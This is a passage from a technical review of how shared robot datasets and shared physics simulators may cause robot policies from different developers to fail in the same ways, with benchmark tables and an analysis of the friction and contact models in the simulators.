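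DROID includes failed attempts, but developers seldom train on them. Khazatsky and colleagues excluded them from their own experiments and from the dataset's stated size. Using them would also take extra work because they have few distinct task labels. In NVIDIA's conversion, the 57,639 successful episodes have 53,086 different labels, while the 14,268 failures share 52, probably because the detailed instructions were written for successes. A developer could use the failures to teach a model what happens when a grasp goes wrong, but they are much less useful for teaching a policy to follow instructions.

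Recoveries are harder to assess because DROID doesn't label them separately. It must contain some, since an operator who drops a spoon and picks it up again may still mark the episode as a success. *Octo* describes the demonstrations in Open X-Embodiment as optimal, which suggests that recoveries are rare there.

The most important gap for household robots is probably examples with people in them. DROID's collection software was meant to prevent common mistakes, including "teleoperator in camera view", so the person most likely to be near the robot is usually out of the picture. The DROID paper gives no count of episodes that show other people or pets. A policy built on a model pretrained on web images may well recognise a child's hand, but it will have few examples, if any, of what the arm should do when a child reaches across the table.

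### What the gaps do to policies

One gap in Bridge has a visible effect. In one of its sink settings, every demonstration begins with the gripper directly above the object to be picked up, so no episode there shows the arm reaching sideways. The OpenVLA paper tests several policies in a recreation of this setting, where the task is to put an eggplant in a pot. Each policy made ten attempts starting directly above the eggplant and ten from a fixed point further away.

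| Policy | Successes from directly above | Successes from further away |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X | 1 | 0 |
| Octo | 5 | 1 |
| RT-2-X | 7 | 5 |
| OpenVLA trained on Bridge alone | 8 | 2 |
| OpenVLA | 10 | 10 |

With ten attempts each, RT-2-X's drop from seven to five could easily be chance, and a longer reach is harder for any robot. Comparing the two versions of OpenVLA is more useful because they differ only in their robot data. The version trained on Bridge alone mostly failed from further away, while the version trained on the full mixture did not have this problem, presumably because the other datasets include plenty of reaching. Octo was trained on much of the same data and still did badly, so including a situation in the training data does not guarantee that a policy will learn from it.

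A dataset may also lack variety in how the robot looks. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA and π0 on Bridge, whose WidowX arm has a black gripper, and tested them on a Franka arm with a white one. Both did poorly. When they added copies of the training videos edited to show other robots doing the same tasks, success rose by 24% for OpenVLA and 45% for π0. The two policies came from different developers but had the same weakness after training on the same recordings. The edited videos keep the original objects and rooms, so they cannot add factories or children that the dataset lacks.

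Other shared failures have nothing to do with missing data. Bridge includes a blue cup in a sink of a similar colour, yet none of the four policies in OpenVLA's tests could handle it reliably, probably because the cup blends into the sink. In the DROID experiments, every policy failed when a desk drawer contained extra objects, whether its training had added DROID, Open X-Embodiment or neither. But all of these policies had learned the task from the same 50 demonstrations, so their training data was not fully separate.

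### How a recording defect spreads

OpenVLA reports a recording defect in the original version of Bridge. The first recorded command in every demonstration was all zeros, which tells the robot not to move.

A policy that accurately learns from demonstrations that begin with the arm still can get stuck. At the start of a task, the camera shows the arm at rest, and the policy has learned to respond to this image by staying still. The arm does not move, so the next image looks the same and produces the same command. Early versions of OpenVLA often froze this way, and deleting the first step of every demonstration stopped the freezing in most cases.

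Google's RT-2-X was trained on the same recordings without that correction, and it often froze too. OpenVLA's developers could not retrain the proprietary model, so they always used its second most likely command, as RT-2-X's own developers had already done. With this workaround, RT-2-X succeeded in 50.6% of the Bridge tests, compared with 70.6% for OpenVLA. The zeros may explain part of the difference, but OpenVLA also had more robot data and a different vision system.

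This is good evidence of a shared fault on real robots. Two groups trained different models on the same defective recordings, both models failed in the same way, and removing the defect largely fixed the problem in the one that its developers could retrain. The fault was easy to notice because the robots didn't move. With a subtler error, such as a dataset that placed every grasp a centimetre too far to the left, developers might blame their own cameras or grippers for years.

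DROID has had several corrections since its release. Its recordings contain pauses, which could teach a policy to hesitate, and developers can now download a filter that keeps only stretches of movement lasting at least a second. *DROID Annotations*, a supplement from the dataset's team, acknowledges that the original camera calibrations, which record where each camera stood relative to the robot, were noisy. It provides more accurate calibrations for about 36,000 episodes, fewer than half of the total, and many of these cover only one of the two tripod cameras. It also supplies the written instructions missing from the version that most developers would have downloaded first.

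Whether a defect matters depends on how people use the data. A policy like OpenVLA maps images directly to commands without using the camera calibration, so calibration errors don't affect it. Those errors matter a lot to anyone reconstructing the scene in 3D, and *PointWorld-DROID*, a set of 3D annotations for training a world model, includes re-optimised camera data.

Corrections also spread more slowly than the data. A new calibration file does not change a policy already trained or a copy of the dataset converted earlier. Versions of DROID also contain different episodes. Khazatsky and colleagues trained on the first 40,000 successful episodes that had instructions at the time, while NVIDIA's conversion has 57,639 successful episodes and the published total is 76,000. Two developers who report training on DROID may therefore have used different episodes with different uncorrected defects.

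## Do robots trained on the same data make the same mistakes?

Robots trained on the same data sometimes make the same mistake. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment in SIMPLER, a simulator that imitates the settings of two of the dataset's parts, Bridge and Fractal. When instructed to put a spoon on a towel, all three policies reached for a Coke can. The spoon task comes from Bridge, and picking up a Coke can occurs only in Fractal.

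Several policies taking the same wrong action is stronger evidence of a common source than several policies failing the same task. If the spoon task were just difficult, one policy might drop the spoon and another might miss the towel. Three policies would probably not all pick up a Coke can unless they had learned the same association from the same recordings. But the demonstration is small, and Xing and colleagues do not report the number of trials or compare the policies with one trained on other data.

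### How separate datasets create shortcuts

Xing and colleagues attribute the error to shortcut learning, in which a policy relies on an incidental cue that accompanied the right action in training. Most sub-datasets cover few tasks and settings, so a certain countertop may appear only in episodes with Coke cans. A policy can then predict the operator's movements from the countertop, with little need for the instruction. Only 165 of the pool's 182,158 tasks occur in more than one sub-dataset, so there are many such cues.

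To measure the problem, Xing and colleagues used pretrained vision models to turn the first image of each episode into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar images have vectors close together. They scored the similarity of two images as e^(−td²), where d is the distance between the vectors and t sets how close they must be to count as similar. Identical images score 1 and very different ones score nearly 0. Two measures follow:

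diversity of a sub-dataset = 1 / (average similarity of two images from it)

disparity of the pool = 1 / (average similarity of two images from different sub-datasets)

A pool of datasets is fragmented when its sub-datasets each have little diversity and differ greatly from one another. The sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment are much less diverse than ordinary image collections such as ImageNet, and even DROID's diversity score is several orders of magnitude lower. The score changes exponentially with squared distance, so a score a thousand times lower does not mean a thousand times fewer scenes.

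A formula shows why fragmentation encourages shortcuts. Suppose two equally large sub-datasets have no tasks or camera viewpoints in common, and within each, every task is equally likely from every viewpoint. Let u be the task and v the viewpoint. Entropy, H, measures variety in bits, and mutual information, I, measures how many bits of information about the task the viewpoint provides.

The viewpoint then reveals which of the two sub-datasets an episode belongs to and nothing else, so I is exactly 1 bit. The entropy of the tasks is the average of their entropies within the two sub-datasets, plus 1 bit for which sub-dataset it is. The same holds for viewpoints. If C is the sum of all four entropies within the sub-datasets, then H(u) + H(v) = C/2 + 2, and

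normalized mutual information = 2I / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4).

If each sub-dataset has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the viewpoint completely determines the task. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8, and the result is 1/3.

More variety makes the shortcut less useful but doesn't remove it. In the second case, the mutual information is still 1 bit, and a policy can still tell from the viewpoint which sub-dataset it is in. But that leaves four possible tasks, so the policy needs the instruction to choose among them.

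Sharing tasks or viewpoints between the sub-datasets weakens the link. Xing and colleagues derive an upper bound that falls to zero when the sub-datasets have all their tasks and viewpoints in common, but the bound can fail if these are common in one sub-dataset and rare in the other. Suppose both contain the same two tasks and two viewpoints. In one, 90% of episodes use the first viewpoint and 90% the first task. In the other, 90% use the second viewpoint and 90% the second task. The bound is zero, yet the normalized mutual information between task and viewpoint is about 0.32. Adding a few episodes from the other laboratory's camera angle may therefore not be enough to break the link.

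### Controlled tests of the explanation

Xing and colleagues tested the explanation in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a Franka arm handles household objects. They built training sets in two halves, each pairing a different range of camera viewpoints with a different set of bowl positions. After training, they swapped the pairings, so a policy that relied on the viewpoint would reach for where the bowl had been in training from that viewpoint.

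They trained three different policies this way: Diffusion Policy, which takes no instructions; MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model; and π0, which Physical Intelligence had already pretrained on a large body of robot data. People watched the videos and scored each trial 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an ambiguous movement and 0 for no shortcut. When the viewpoint ranges were narrow and far apart, all three policies relied on the shortcut and never succeeded, including π0 despite its pretraining. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together made the policies rely on the shortcut less and allowed some successes.

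When each task had its own viewpoint, increasing the number of viewpoints from two to ten reduced MiniVLA's success under swapped task-viewpoint pairings to zero. Some real sub-datasets also tie tasks to incidental features of the scene. In one from Berkeley, the background changed over time as people moved about, so particular tasks coincide with particular backgrounds.

Xing and colleagues tested π0 on a real arm with two cameras. In the training data, the arm moved a tissue bag when the left camera was filming and a snack bag when the right one was, with 20 demonstrations of each. Both bags were always on the table. The researchers then asked the arm to move each bag using the other camera's view, with ten trials per condition.

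| Training data | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Plus a third object seen from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| Plus generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The demonstrations with the third object never showed the tissue bag from the right or the snack bag from the left. They helped anyway, presumably because the viewpoint no longer determined the task. The result in the last row makes it less likely that they helped simply by adding data, because it involved no new demonstrations, only copies of the existing images redrawn from the other side.

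Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified which cues policies rely on when trained on all of Open X-Embodiment. Their measures mainly capture visual features irrelevant to the task, because they had no good way to measure the variety of grasps or object positions. They did not show that editing images works for millions of episodes, and they tested few real robots, tasks and settings. They also did not examine whether a different architecture or training objective would resist shortcuts.

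Later work suggests that such policies do not ignore language completely. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that policies keep going to the original object after the instruction changes, even though the new target can be read from their internal activity and the new wording alters the movements they predict. The instruction's effect is too weak to change which object the arm reaches for.

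### Several policies on the same tests

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies on LIBERO tasks with seven kinds of change, such as moving the camera or starting the arm in a different pose. The versions tested had been prepared for LIBERO, so all ten had learned from its demonstrations. The table gives success rates in percent on the final set of 10,030 tasks.

| Policy | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Instruction reworded | Objects moved or added | All seven changes |
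|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4 | 31.9 | 79.5 | 74.2 | 69.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 10.4 | 38.7 | 70.5 | 69.9 | 55.8 |
| π0 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 58.8 | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| π0-FAST | 65.1 | 21.6 | 61.0 | 68.8 | 61.6 |
| UniVLA | 1.8 | 46.2 | 69.6 | 31.9 | 42.9 |
| WorldVLA | 0.1 | 27.9 | 41.6 | 38.0 | 25.0 |

Every policy in the table did badly when the arm started in a different position, but their other weaknesses differed. π0 and π0-FAST come from the same company and differ mainly in how they represent movements, yet one succeeded about five times as often as the other when the camera was moved.

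It is hard to tell from such averages how often two models fail the same tasks. OpenVLA-OFT fails 30.4% of tasks and π0-FAST fails 38.4%, so both could fail on anywhere between 0% and 30.4% of tasks. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 11.7%. The breakdown by kind of change allows a better estimate. If failures were independent only within each of the seven kinds, both models would fail on 14.7% of tasks. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.13, which arises only because some kinds of change are harder than others for both models. The estimate doesn't account for individual tasks within a kind that are hard for both.

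Fei and colleagues have the data to go further. They graded every task by how many of four policies solved it, but published the proportions only as a chart. They had also removed tasks that all or most policies solved, which makes sense for a benchmark but discards joint successes, so the policies look less alike than they are.

They also ran an approximate test of whether gaps in the data cause failures. They retrained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 extra simulated demonstrations that varied the camera, lighting and background but not the arm's starting pose. With a moved camera, the retrained policy succeeded 92.8% of the time, up from 55.6% for an earlier version trained on all the LIBERO tasks. With a different starting pose, success rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The policy improved most where the new data filled a gap, although the new camera angles were only about 5° from those in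 the test.

Success rates fell even further in *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). OpenVLA and π0 both succeed in more than 90% of standard LIBERO tasks, but neither succeeded at all once the objects had moved. π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks. Some errors again looked like replays of a demonstration. For example, when the salad dressing was gone, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle had been.

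Two policies that fail every task with moved objects share a blind spot, but a test made up only of those tasks would show zero covariance between their failures, because their joint failure rate and the rate expected by chance are both 100%. The correlation appears only if the test also includes tasks they can do. If half the tasks had moved objects and half were standard tasks that each policy fails 5% of the time, both policies would fail together on about 50% of tasks, against 28% expected by chance. Any figure for correlated failure therefore depends heavily on which situations are tested.

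In *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) offer a possible reason for the replays. They built a system that finds similar moments in the LIBERO demonstrations and copies the recorded movements. With no policy training, it succeeded in 91.7% of the standard tasks. The movements of nine public VLAs also stayed close to the demonstrations. Policies that mostly reproduce nearby demonstrations should make the same wrong movement wherever the nearest demonstration is misleading. But copying alone doesn't explain the trained policies' fragility, since the copying system's performance dropped less under the LIBERO-Plus changes than that of any trained policy in the comparison.

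Newer policies do better but still have some of the same weaknesses. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a policy scored 80% on LIBERO-Plus without extra training for that benchmark. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), GR00T N1.7's success rate fell from 63% to 29% as the camera moved further from its usual position.

### Where policies succeed and fail together

*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest published figures on joint outcomes. It tested three policies on the same 1,000 simulated scenes, where the robot had to pick up a named object with others around it. The policies, all fine-tuned on DROID, were π0.5; MolmoAct2, a VLA that also reasons about depth; and DreamZero, a world action model. All three succeeded in 38 scenes, about seven times the 5.5 expected if their successes were independent.

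Guru and colleagues don't give the number of joint failures, but their results imply a minimum for each pair of policies. Any two policies must both have succeeded in at least those 38 scenes. The policies' separate success rates were 14.1% for π0.5, 18.0% for DreamZero and 17.2% for MolmoAct2.

| Pair | Scenes both would fail by chance | Scenes both failed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 and DreamZero | 704 | 717 |
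| π0.5 and MolmoAct2 | 711 | 725 |
| DreamZero and MolmoAct2 | 679 | 686 |

All three pairs of policies failed together more often than expected by chance, with correlations of at least 0.05 to 0.10. The true values are probably higher, because two policies must sometimes have succeeded where the third failed.

Guru and colleagues suspect that DROID caused the policies' correlated failures. They had a language model count the objects near the target in 396 DROID episodes, and only about 17% had four or more. In cluttered scenes, the policies mostly failed by going for the wrong object. But this doesn't show that DROID caused the correlation, because the comparison included no policy trained without it. Differences in clutter between scenes would also make policies succeed and fail together, whatever their training.

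*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on real robots that could show how often any two policies fail on the same task, but its main text gives average progress and rankings instead. Evaluators at seven universities chose their own scenes and tasks and ran two policies on each without knowing which was which. They then ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 attempts.

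The ranking method accounts for shared difficulty by estimating how hard each group of tasks is, with an adjustment for each policy. It ranked policies more accurately than standard methods that ignore the task, which suggests that differences in task difficulty affected the comparison. All seven policies were trained on DROID and descended from PaliGemma, so even a full count of joint failures would not separate the effect of the shared data from that of the shared base model.

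*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares a new training method with a baseline task by task on 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks and finds considerable disagreement between them. When both used a model called Wan, their results differed on 59 of roughly 240 tasks with a moved camera. The new method alone succeeded on 31 of these and the baseline alone on 28, so their averages were almost equal. Some of this disagreement is luck, because each policy had only one attempt per task.

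| Study | Policies | Setting | Joint outcomes published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues | 10 | Simulation | Chart of how many of four policies solved each task |
| Zhou and colleagues | 3 | Simulation | None; success rates |
| Atreya and colleagues | 7 | Real robots | None in the main text; averages and rankings |
| Guru and colleagues | 5 | Simulation | Scenes in which three policies all succeeded |
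| *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* | 2 pairs | Simulation | Tasks on which only one of a pair succeeded |

### Other explanations

The robots' failures overlap partly because some tasks are hard. Guru and colleagues also tested TiPToP, a planning system that combines separate modules and wasn't fine-tuned on DROID. It succeeded nearly twice as often as the best of the trained policies, but clutter also reduced its success considerably. Clutter is therefore also hard for robots that don't share DROID's gaps. The researchers kept only scenes that a planner with full knowledge of the objects' positions could solve, so clutter didn't make the tasks impossible.

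Similar architectures are a weaker explanation. The three policies with the correlated successes have different designs, and so do the three that learned the viewpoint shortcut in LIBERO. But architecture does affect how a robot fails. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), several policies were tested on the same low-cost arm. All of them often got stuck repeating a movement or lost their grip, but they differed greatly in how well they recovered.

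The sensors can matter more than either. When someone moves one of its cameras, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds 56.4% of the time if it also has a wrist camera and 10.4% if it doesn't, although the demonstrations come from the same benchmark. The wrist camera moves with the arm, so its view of the object changes little when the other camera is moved. Robots trained on the same recordings but fitted with different cameras may therefore have quite different blind spots.

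In LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA each succeeded in no more than 2.2% of the tasks with a moved camera. All three use a single outside camera and were trained on demonstrations filmed from a fixed viewpoint. A common pretrained vision model cannot explain their failures, because the three build on different pretrained models, and OpenVLA-OFT did far better than OpenVLA with the same one.

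The pretrained model could still affect other things, such as which objects a policy recognises. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) examines how the choice of pretrained model affects a policy's tendency to follow visual shortcuts.

The best evidence that data cause shared failures comes from experiments that changed the data, such as removing the zero commands from Bridge or adding the third object in the π0 test. Each experiment shows that a particular flaw in the data causes a particular failure, but none measures how much of the overlap in failures between two makers' robots comes from sharing a dataset.

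### Evidence from other fields

Bommasani and colleagues' finding about automated decisions supports the general idea that shared data can cause correlated failures. But the systems they studied made single decisions from fixed records, while a robot can sometimes correct a movement that starts badly.

Their measure divides the share of people whom all the systems fail by the share expected if the failures were independent. This ratio is hard to compare between systems with very different failure rates. If two robots each fail 5% of the time, the ratio can be as high as 20. Guru and colleagues' policies failed more than 80% of the time, so the ratio for any pair could not exceed about 1.2, even if one policy failed only when the other did.

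Research on language models has better controls for difficulty than the robot studies. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten benchmarks and counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer. To allow for questions with one tempting wrong answer, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong models would agree on each question. On their corrected scale, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is the maximum possible.

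Models whose free-form writing had similar patterns shared more wrong answers. Agreement was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar, which was still higher than chance. The relation held after controlling for the models' ability and for similarity in the meaning of their answers, but it was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22 between distance in writing patterns and shared error.

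Tieman and Markou inferred how similar the models were from their outputs and did not examine their training data, so the study can't show that shared data caused the shared errors. Researchers could apply the same method to robots by recording which wrong action each policy took in a scene. They could then check whether, among the policies that failed there, pairs trained on a common dataset chose the same wrong action more often than other pairs. If three arms wrongly reached for the same Coke can, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared blind spot than if all three dropped a spoon.

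### Fewer failures, but more of them shared

One could object that pooling data makes every robot better. If it prevents most failures, it may not matter that robots share more of the failures that remain.

There is good evidence that pooling robot data improves performance. O'Neill and colleagues found that in laboratories with little data, a policy trained on the pool, RT-1-X, succeeded about 50% more often on average than the methods those laboratories had developed for their own robots. On the tasks from Bridge, the larger RT-2-X succeeded in 75.8% of trials, compared with 27.3% for its predecessor RT-2, which was trained without the pool.

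The benefits were uneven. RT-1-X did not beat the policies of laboratories that already had large datasets, and RT-2-X did no better than RT-2 with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds. Ji and colleagues note that policies trained on the pool typically do much better on robots that are well represented in it.

Whether pooling also reduces joint failures depends on how correlated the robots' failures are. If two robots each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). The table uses hypothetical failure rates to compare two robots trained separately with two better robots trained on shared data.

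| Each robot fails | Correlation | Both fail | Second robot fails when the first has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 4% | 0.1 | 0.5% | 14% |
| 4% | 0.22 | 1.0% | 25% |
| 4% | 0.5 | 2.1% | 52% |

At a correlation of 0.1 between the two robots' failures, sharing data reduces both individual and joint failures. At about 0.22, joint failures are as common as they were without sharing. At 0.5, each robot fails less than half as often as before, but the two fail together twice as often.

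The correlation of 0.13 calculated for OpenVLA-OFT and π0-FAST is below the break-even point, but it leaves out any overlap within each kind of change. The figure of 0.05 to 0.10 for the three DROID policies is a minimum, so the true correlation could also be above or below the break-even point. Both estimates come from simulations in which the policies fail far more than 4% of the time. They also include correlation that would exist without shared data, whereas the table's separately trained robots have none. If separately trained robots had a correlation of 0.1, both would fail in 1.9% of cases, and the break-even point for the shared-data robots would rise to about 0.45.

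Someone who owns one robot is better off with a 4% failure rate than a 10% rate, however strongly its failures correlate with those of other robots. The correlation matters to a warehouse that sends a second robot to finish what the first could not.

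## Do robots trained in the same simulated physics inherit the same errors?

A policy trained in simulation can depend heavily on the simulator's physics engine. In one experiment, a humanoid policy succeeded in 96% of attempts in the simulator where it was trained, but in only 4% in another. So if two makers train in the same engine, their robots could inherit the same errors. But many engine errors don't affect a given task, and makers can correct some of them by measuring their own robots.

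### One simulation step

An engine advances the simulated world in steps of a few thousandths of a second. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of the engine's documentation, gives the equation behind each step:

M v̇ + c = τ + Jᵀf

Here v̇ is the acceleration of the joints and objects, M is their inertia, c covers gravity and the effects of rotation, and τ is the force from motors and other known sources. J converts the contact forces, f, into forces on the joints. Everything except f and v̇ follows directly from the current positions, speeds and commands, so the main difficulty is calculating the contact forces.

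The motor model supplies part of τ. MuJoCo's standard motor produces a force proportional to the command, adjusted for the joint's position and speed. Unless the developer adds a filter, the force responds to the command immediately. Real motors lag behind their commands, and their gears have backlash, a little free play before the teeth engage. Aljalbout and colleagues add that simulators rarely model batteries, although a motor's maximum torque falls with the voltage. A humanoid that learned to catch its balance with a fast step may lack the torque for it when its battery is low.

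Physics engines replace detailed shapes with simpler ones to find contacts quickly. According to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration*, MuJoCo accepts only convex collision meshes, meaning shapes without hollows. It wraps any other mesh in a convex hull, the shape a tight rubber sheet would take around it. The hull of a mug fills both the cup and the gap inside the handle, so a simulated finger cannot hook through the handle, even though the rendered image shows the gap. When PhysX runs on a graphics processor, its hulls can have at most 64 vertices and faces, and NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations* warns that they can fit an object poorly. Developers can instead split the object into several convex parts or use a more exact representation, but both slow the simulation.

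The engine then has to calculate the contact forces. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) describes practical contact models as "phenomenological", because they reproduce what contacts do and not the microscopic processes that cause it. Ideally, a model obeys three rules:

- Objects can push each other apart but not pull, and only where they touch (the Signorini condition).
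- Friction cannot exceed a coefficient, μ, times the force N that presses the surfaces together (Coulomb's law).
- Friction on a sliding object acts in the direction that removes the most energy.

Obeying all three rules exactly creates a mathematical problem that is hard to solve, so most engines relax at least one. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) compared how engines handle the rules and found that some common approximations can severely widen the reality gap. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 methods for training robot hands, draws on that comparison.

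MuJoCo relaxes the first rule by making every contact slightly soft. An object in a simulated gripper sinks a little into the fingers, to a depth that depends on the chosen stiffness. It can also creep through the grip when friction should hold it. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) notes that this softening has caused unphysical behaviour during slip. MuJoCo's extra calculation to suppress the creep is off by default. MuJoCo's developers argue that soft contacts are often more realistic, since real materials deform and the parts of a robot that touch things are usually soft. But in their model, every object recovers its shape before the next contact, so a slow-recovering foam pressed twice in quick succession resists equally both times, unlike real foam.

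By default, PhysX treats contacts between rigid objects as hard. According to NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Dynamics*, it applies friction at no more than two points in each contact patch, so a box resting on its four corners gets friction at only two of them. Unity, whose game engine uses PhysX, traced a bug to this method and warned developers that the result will never be symmetrical. A robot that practises turning a tray on a table could learn that one direction takes less effort than the other. PhysX also models bounce with a single ratio of the speed after impact to the speed before, although a real object's bounce depends on how fast and where it hits.

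Most engines approximate contact forces in repeated steps and stop early to save time. This causes more trouble in grasping than in walking, because several fingers press on a light object at once. According to Abuelsamen, Le Lidec and colleagues found that some solvers, which handle contacts one at a time, add false jamming forces to a grasp. These forces vanish once the object starts to slide. A policy could learn a grip that works only because of them.

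Finally, the engine uses the accelerations to update speeds and positions. A fingertip closing at half a metre per second travels 1 mm in MuJoCo's default step of 2 milliseconds, and about 4 mm in the 1/120-second step that NVIDIA's older simulator, Isaac Gym, uses for a robot hand. If the engine doesn't fully stop the finger at the surface, the finger can end the step inside the object. Abuelsamen describes an early comparison in which researchers lengthened the step until a simulated hand lost its grip on a capsule. The longest workable steps differed by a factor of 500 between engines. MuJoCo did best, but its own developers ran the test and used only simple shapes.

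Cables and cloth add further errors because they bend. According to NVIDIA's list of limitations, PhysX has no static friction for deformable objects, so a simulated towel starts to slide too easily. The engine also uses only the towel's friction value, which makes the towel equally slippery on glass and on rubber.

The table compares PhysX, MuJoCo and Newton. Newton offers several solvers, and the last column describes the one based on MuJoCo.

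| | PhysX | MuJoCo | Newton with its MuJoCo solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between rigid objects | Hard by default | Soft | Soft |
| Friction | At up to two points per patch | Pyramid by default | Pyramid by default |
| Hollow objects | Hull, several convex parts or a more exact shape | Hull for each mesh | Hull, or Newton's own collision detection |
| Cables and cloth | Deformable objects without static friction | Built-in soft bodies | Other Newton solvers |

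### Why randomization cannot correct every error

Domain randomization helps when a number in the simulator is wrong, but it works less well for structural errors, such as the friction "pyramid" in the table, where the equation has the wrong form.

On a real surface with the same friction in every direction, the sideways force f can reach μN whichever way it points. If f1 and f2 are its components along two perpendicular axes, the possible forces fill a circle: f1² + f2² ≤ (μN)². Curved limits are slower to compute with, so some engines replace the circle with a square standing on one corner:

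|f1| + |f2| ≤ μN

Adding the pressing force as a third dimension turns the circle into a cone and the square into a pyramid. Along either axis, the limit is still μN. Along the diagonal, f1 and f2 both equal f/√2, so √2 f ≤ μN. This limits f to about 0.71 μN, so the simulated contact slips at a force 29% too low.

Suppose a finger presses on a surface with 10 newtons and the true coefficient of friction is 0.5. The table shows how much sideways force the contact resists, in newtons.

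| Direction | Real surface | Pyramid, μ = 0.5 | Pyramid, μ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along an axis | 5.0 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Along the diagonal | 5.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

Raising μ corrects friction along the diagonal but makes it 41% too strong along the axes. Randomizing μ changes the size of the square but not its shape, so the policy never trains on a surface that grips equally in all directions.

The effect on the robot depends on the task. A policy trained with a wide range of μ will probably learn to squeeze hard enough for the weak diagonal, which won't damage a tin but might crush a paper cup. If the robot has to push a plate diagonally across a table, the real plate will resist more than it did in simulation. Randomization may still be enough if the policy can detect that the plate is lagging and push harder.

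MuJoCo's *XML Reference* lists the pyramid as the default, which sometimes makes the solver faster and more robust, but describes the rounded alternative, the elliptic cone, as closer to physical reality. Newton's MuJoCo solver also defaults to the pyramid. Genesis, another open-source simulator, replaces the cone with a pyramid too, which makes friction depend slightly on direction, according to Genesis' *Rigid Collision Resolution*. Abuelsamen places PhysX in the same group, but according to NVIDIA's documentation, the PhysX solver used in Isaac Gym instead works with the combined friction along the two axes. An alternative solver handles each axis separately, which can produce asymmetries.

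In MuJoCo, a developer can remove this error by changing one setting. Other structural errors are harder to notice because randomization appears to cover them. In *Torsion_friction and rolling_friction (PhysX backend)*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the Isaac developer Kier Storey explains that PhysX ignores the setting for rolling friction. If a developer randomized this setting across thousands of simulated worlds, a can would roll the same way in all of them.

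### Training in several simulators at once

In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how much policies depend on the simulator they are trained in. They trained policies for the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, to imitate 14 recorded human motions. Some policies trained in only one of three simulators (Isaac Gym, its successor Isaac Sim, or Genesis), while others trained in two or three at once.

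The researchers then tested the policies in MuJoCo, which none had trained in, without randomizing its physical settings. An attempt failed if the average position error across the robot's body exceeded half a metre at any moment. The table also gives the average position error in MuJoCo in millimetres.

| Trained in | Success in Isaac Gym | Success in Isaac Sim | Success in MuJoCo | Error in MuJoCo |
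|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 12.1% | 176 |
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32.1% | 50.0% | 214 |
| Isaac Sim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 3.6% | 175 |
| Isaac Sim and Genesis | 40.0% | 100% | 10.0% | 175 |
| All three | 92.9% | 100% | 56.4% | Lowest |

Policies trained in a single simulator clearly inherited something from it. They succeeded in at least 95.7% of attempts in that simulator but often failed elsewhere. For example, the success rate of the policy trained in Isaac Gym fell to 22.9% in Genesis, another simulator.

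The advantage of training in all three simulators is less certain. Lei and colleagues emphasise a gain of 52.8 percentage points over the Isaac Sim policy, which was the weakest in MuJoCo, but the gain over the Isaac Gym policy was only 6.4 points. The published rates are consistent with ten attempts at each motion, which would make that smaller gain nine attempts out of 140. Attempts at the same motion tend to succeed or fail together, so this could easily be chance. The policy trained in Isaac Sim and Genesis also did slightly worse in MuJoCo than the one trained in Genesis alone, so adding a simulator didn't always help.

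The evidence of a benefit is better in Isaac Gym. A policy trained only in Genesis succeeded there in 4.3% of attempts and one trained only in Isaac Sim in 14.3%, but a policy trained in both succeeded in 40%. Training in a second simulator could also improve accuracy in the first. Adding Genesis to training in Isaac Gym left the success rate in Isaac Gym at 100% and reduced the average position error from 140 to 109 mm.

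The simulators have to run together for this to work. When Lei and colleagues trained policies in one simulator after another, the gains were small, and success in Isaac Gym and MuJoCo was lower than with single-simulator training. They attribute this to the policy forgetting what it had learned in the earlier simulators. Running all three in parallel took 5.0 seconds per training round, compared with 4.7 for Genesis alone and 2.1 for Isaac Gym alone.

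Lei and colleagues also compared their method with domain randomization, using a single motion called Kobe. Policies trained in Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim with randomized settings succeeded in 10% of the MuJoCo tests, and so did a policy trained in both simulators. A policy trained in those two and Genesis succeeded every time. This is consistent with randomization leaving a structural error in place, but one motion is weak evidence. Genesis handles contact similarly to MuJoCo, so adding it may have made training more like the test without making it more realistic. But similar contact models are not enough on their own, since the policy trained only in Genesis did badly in MuJoCo.

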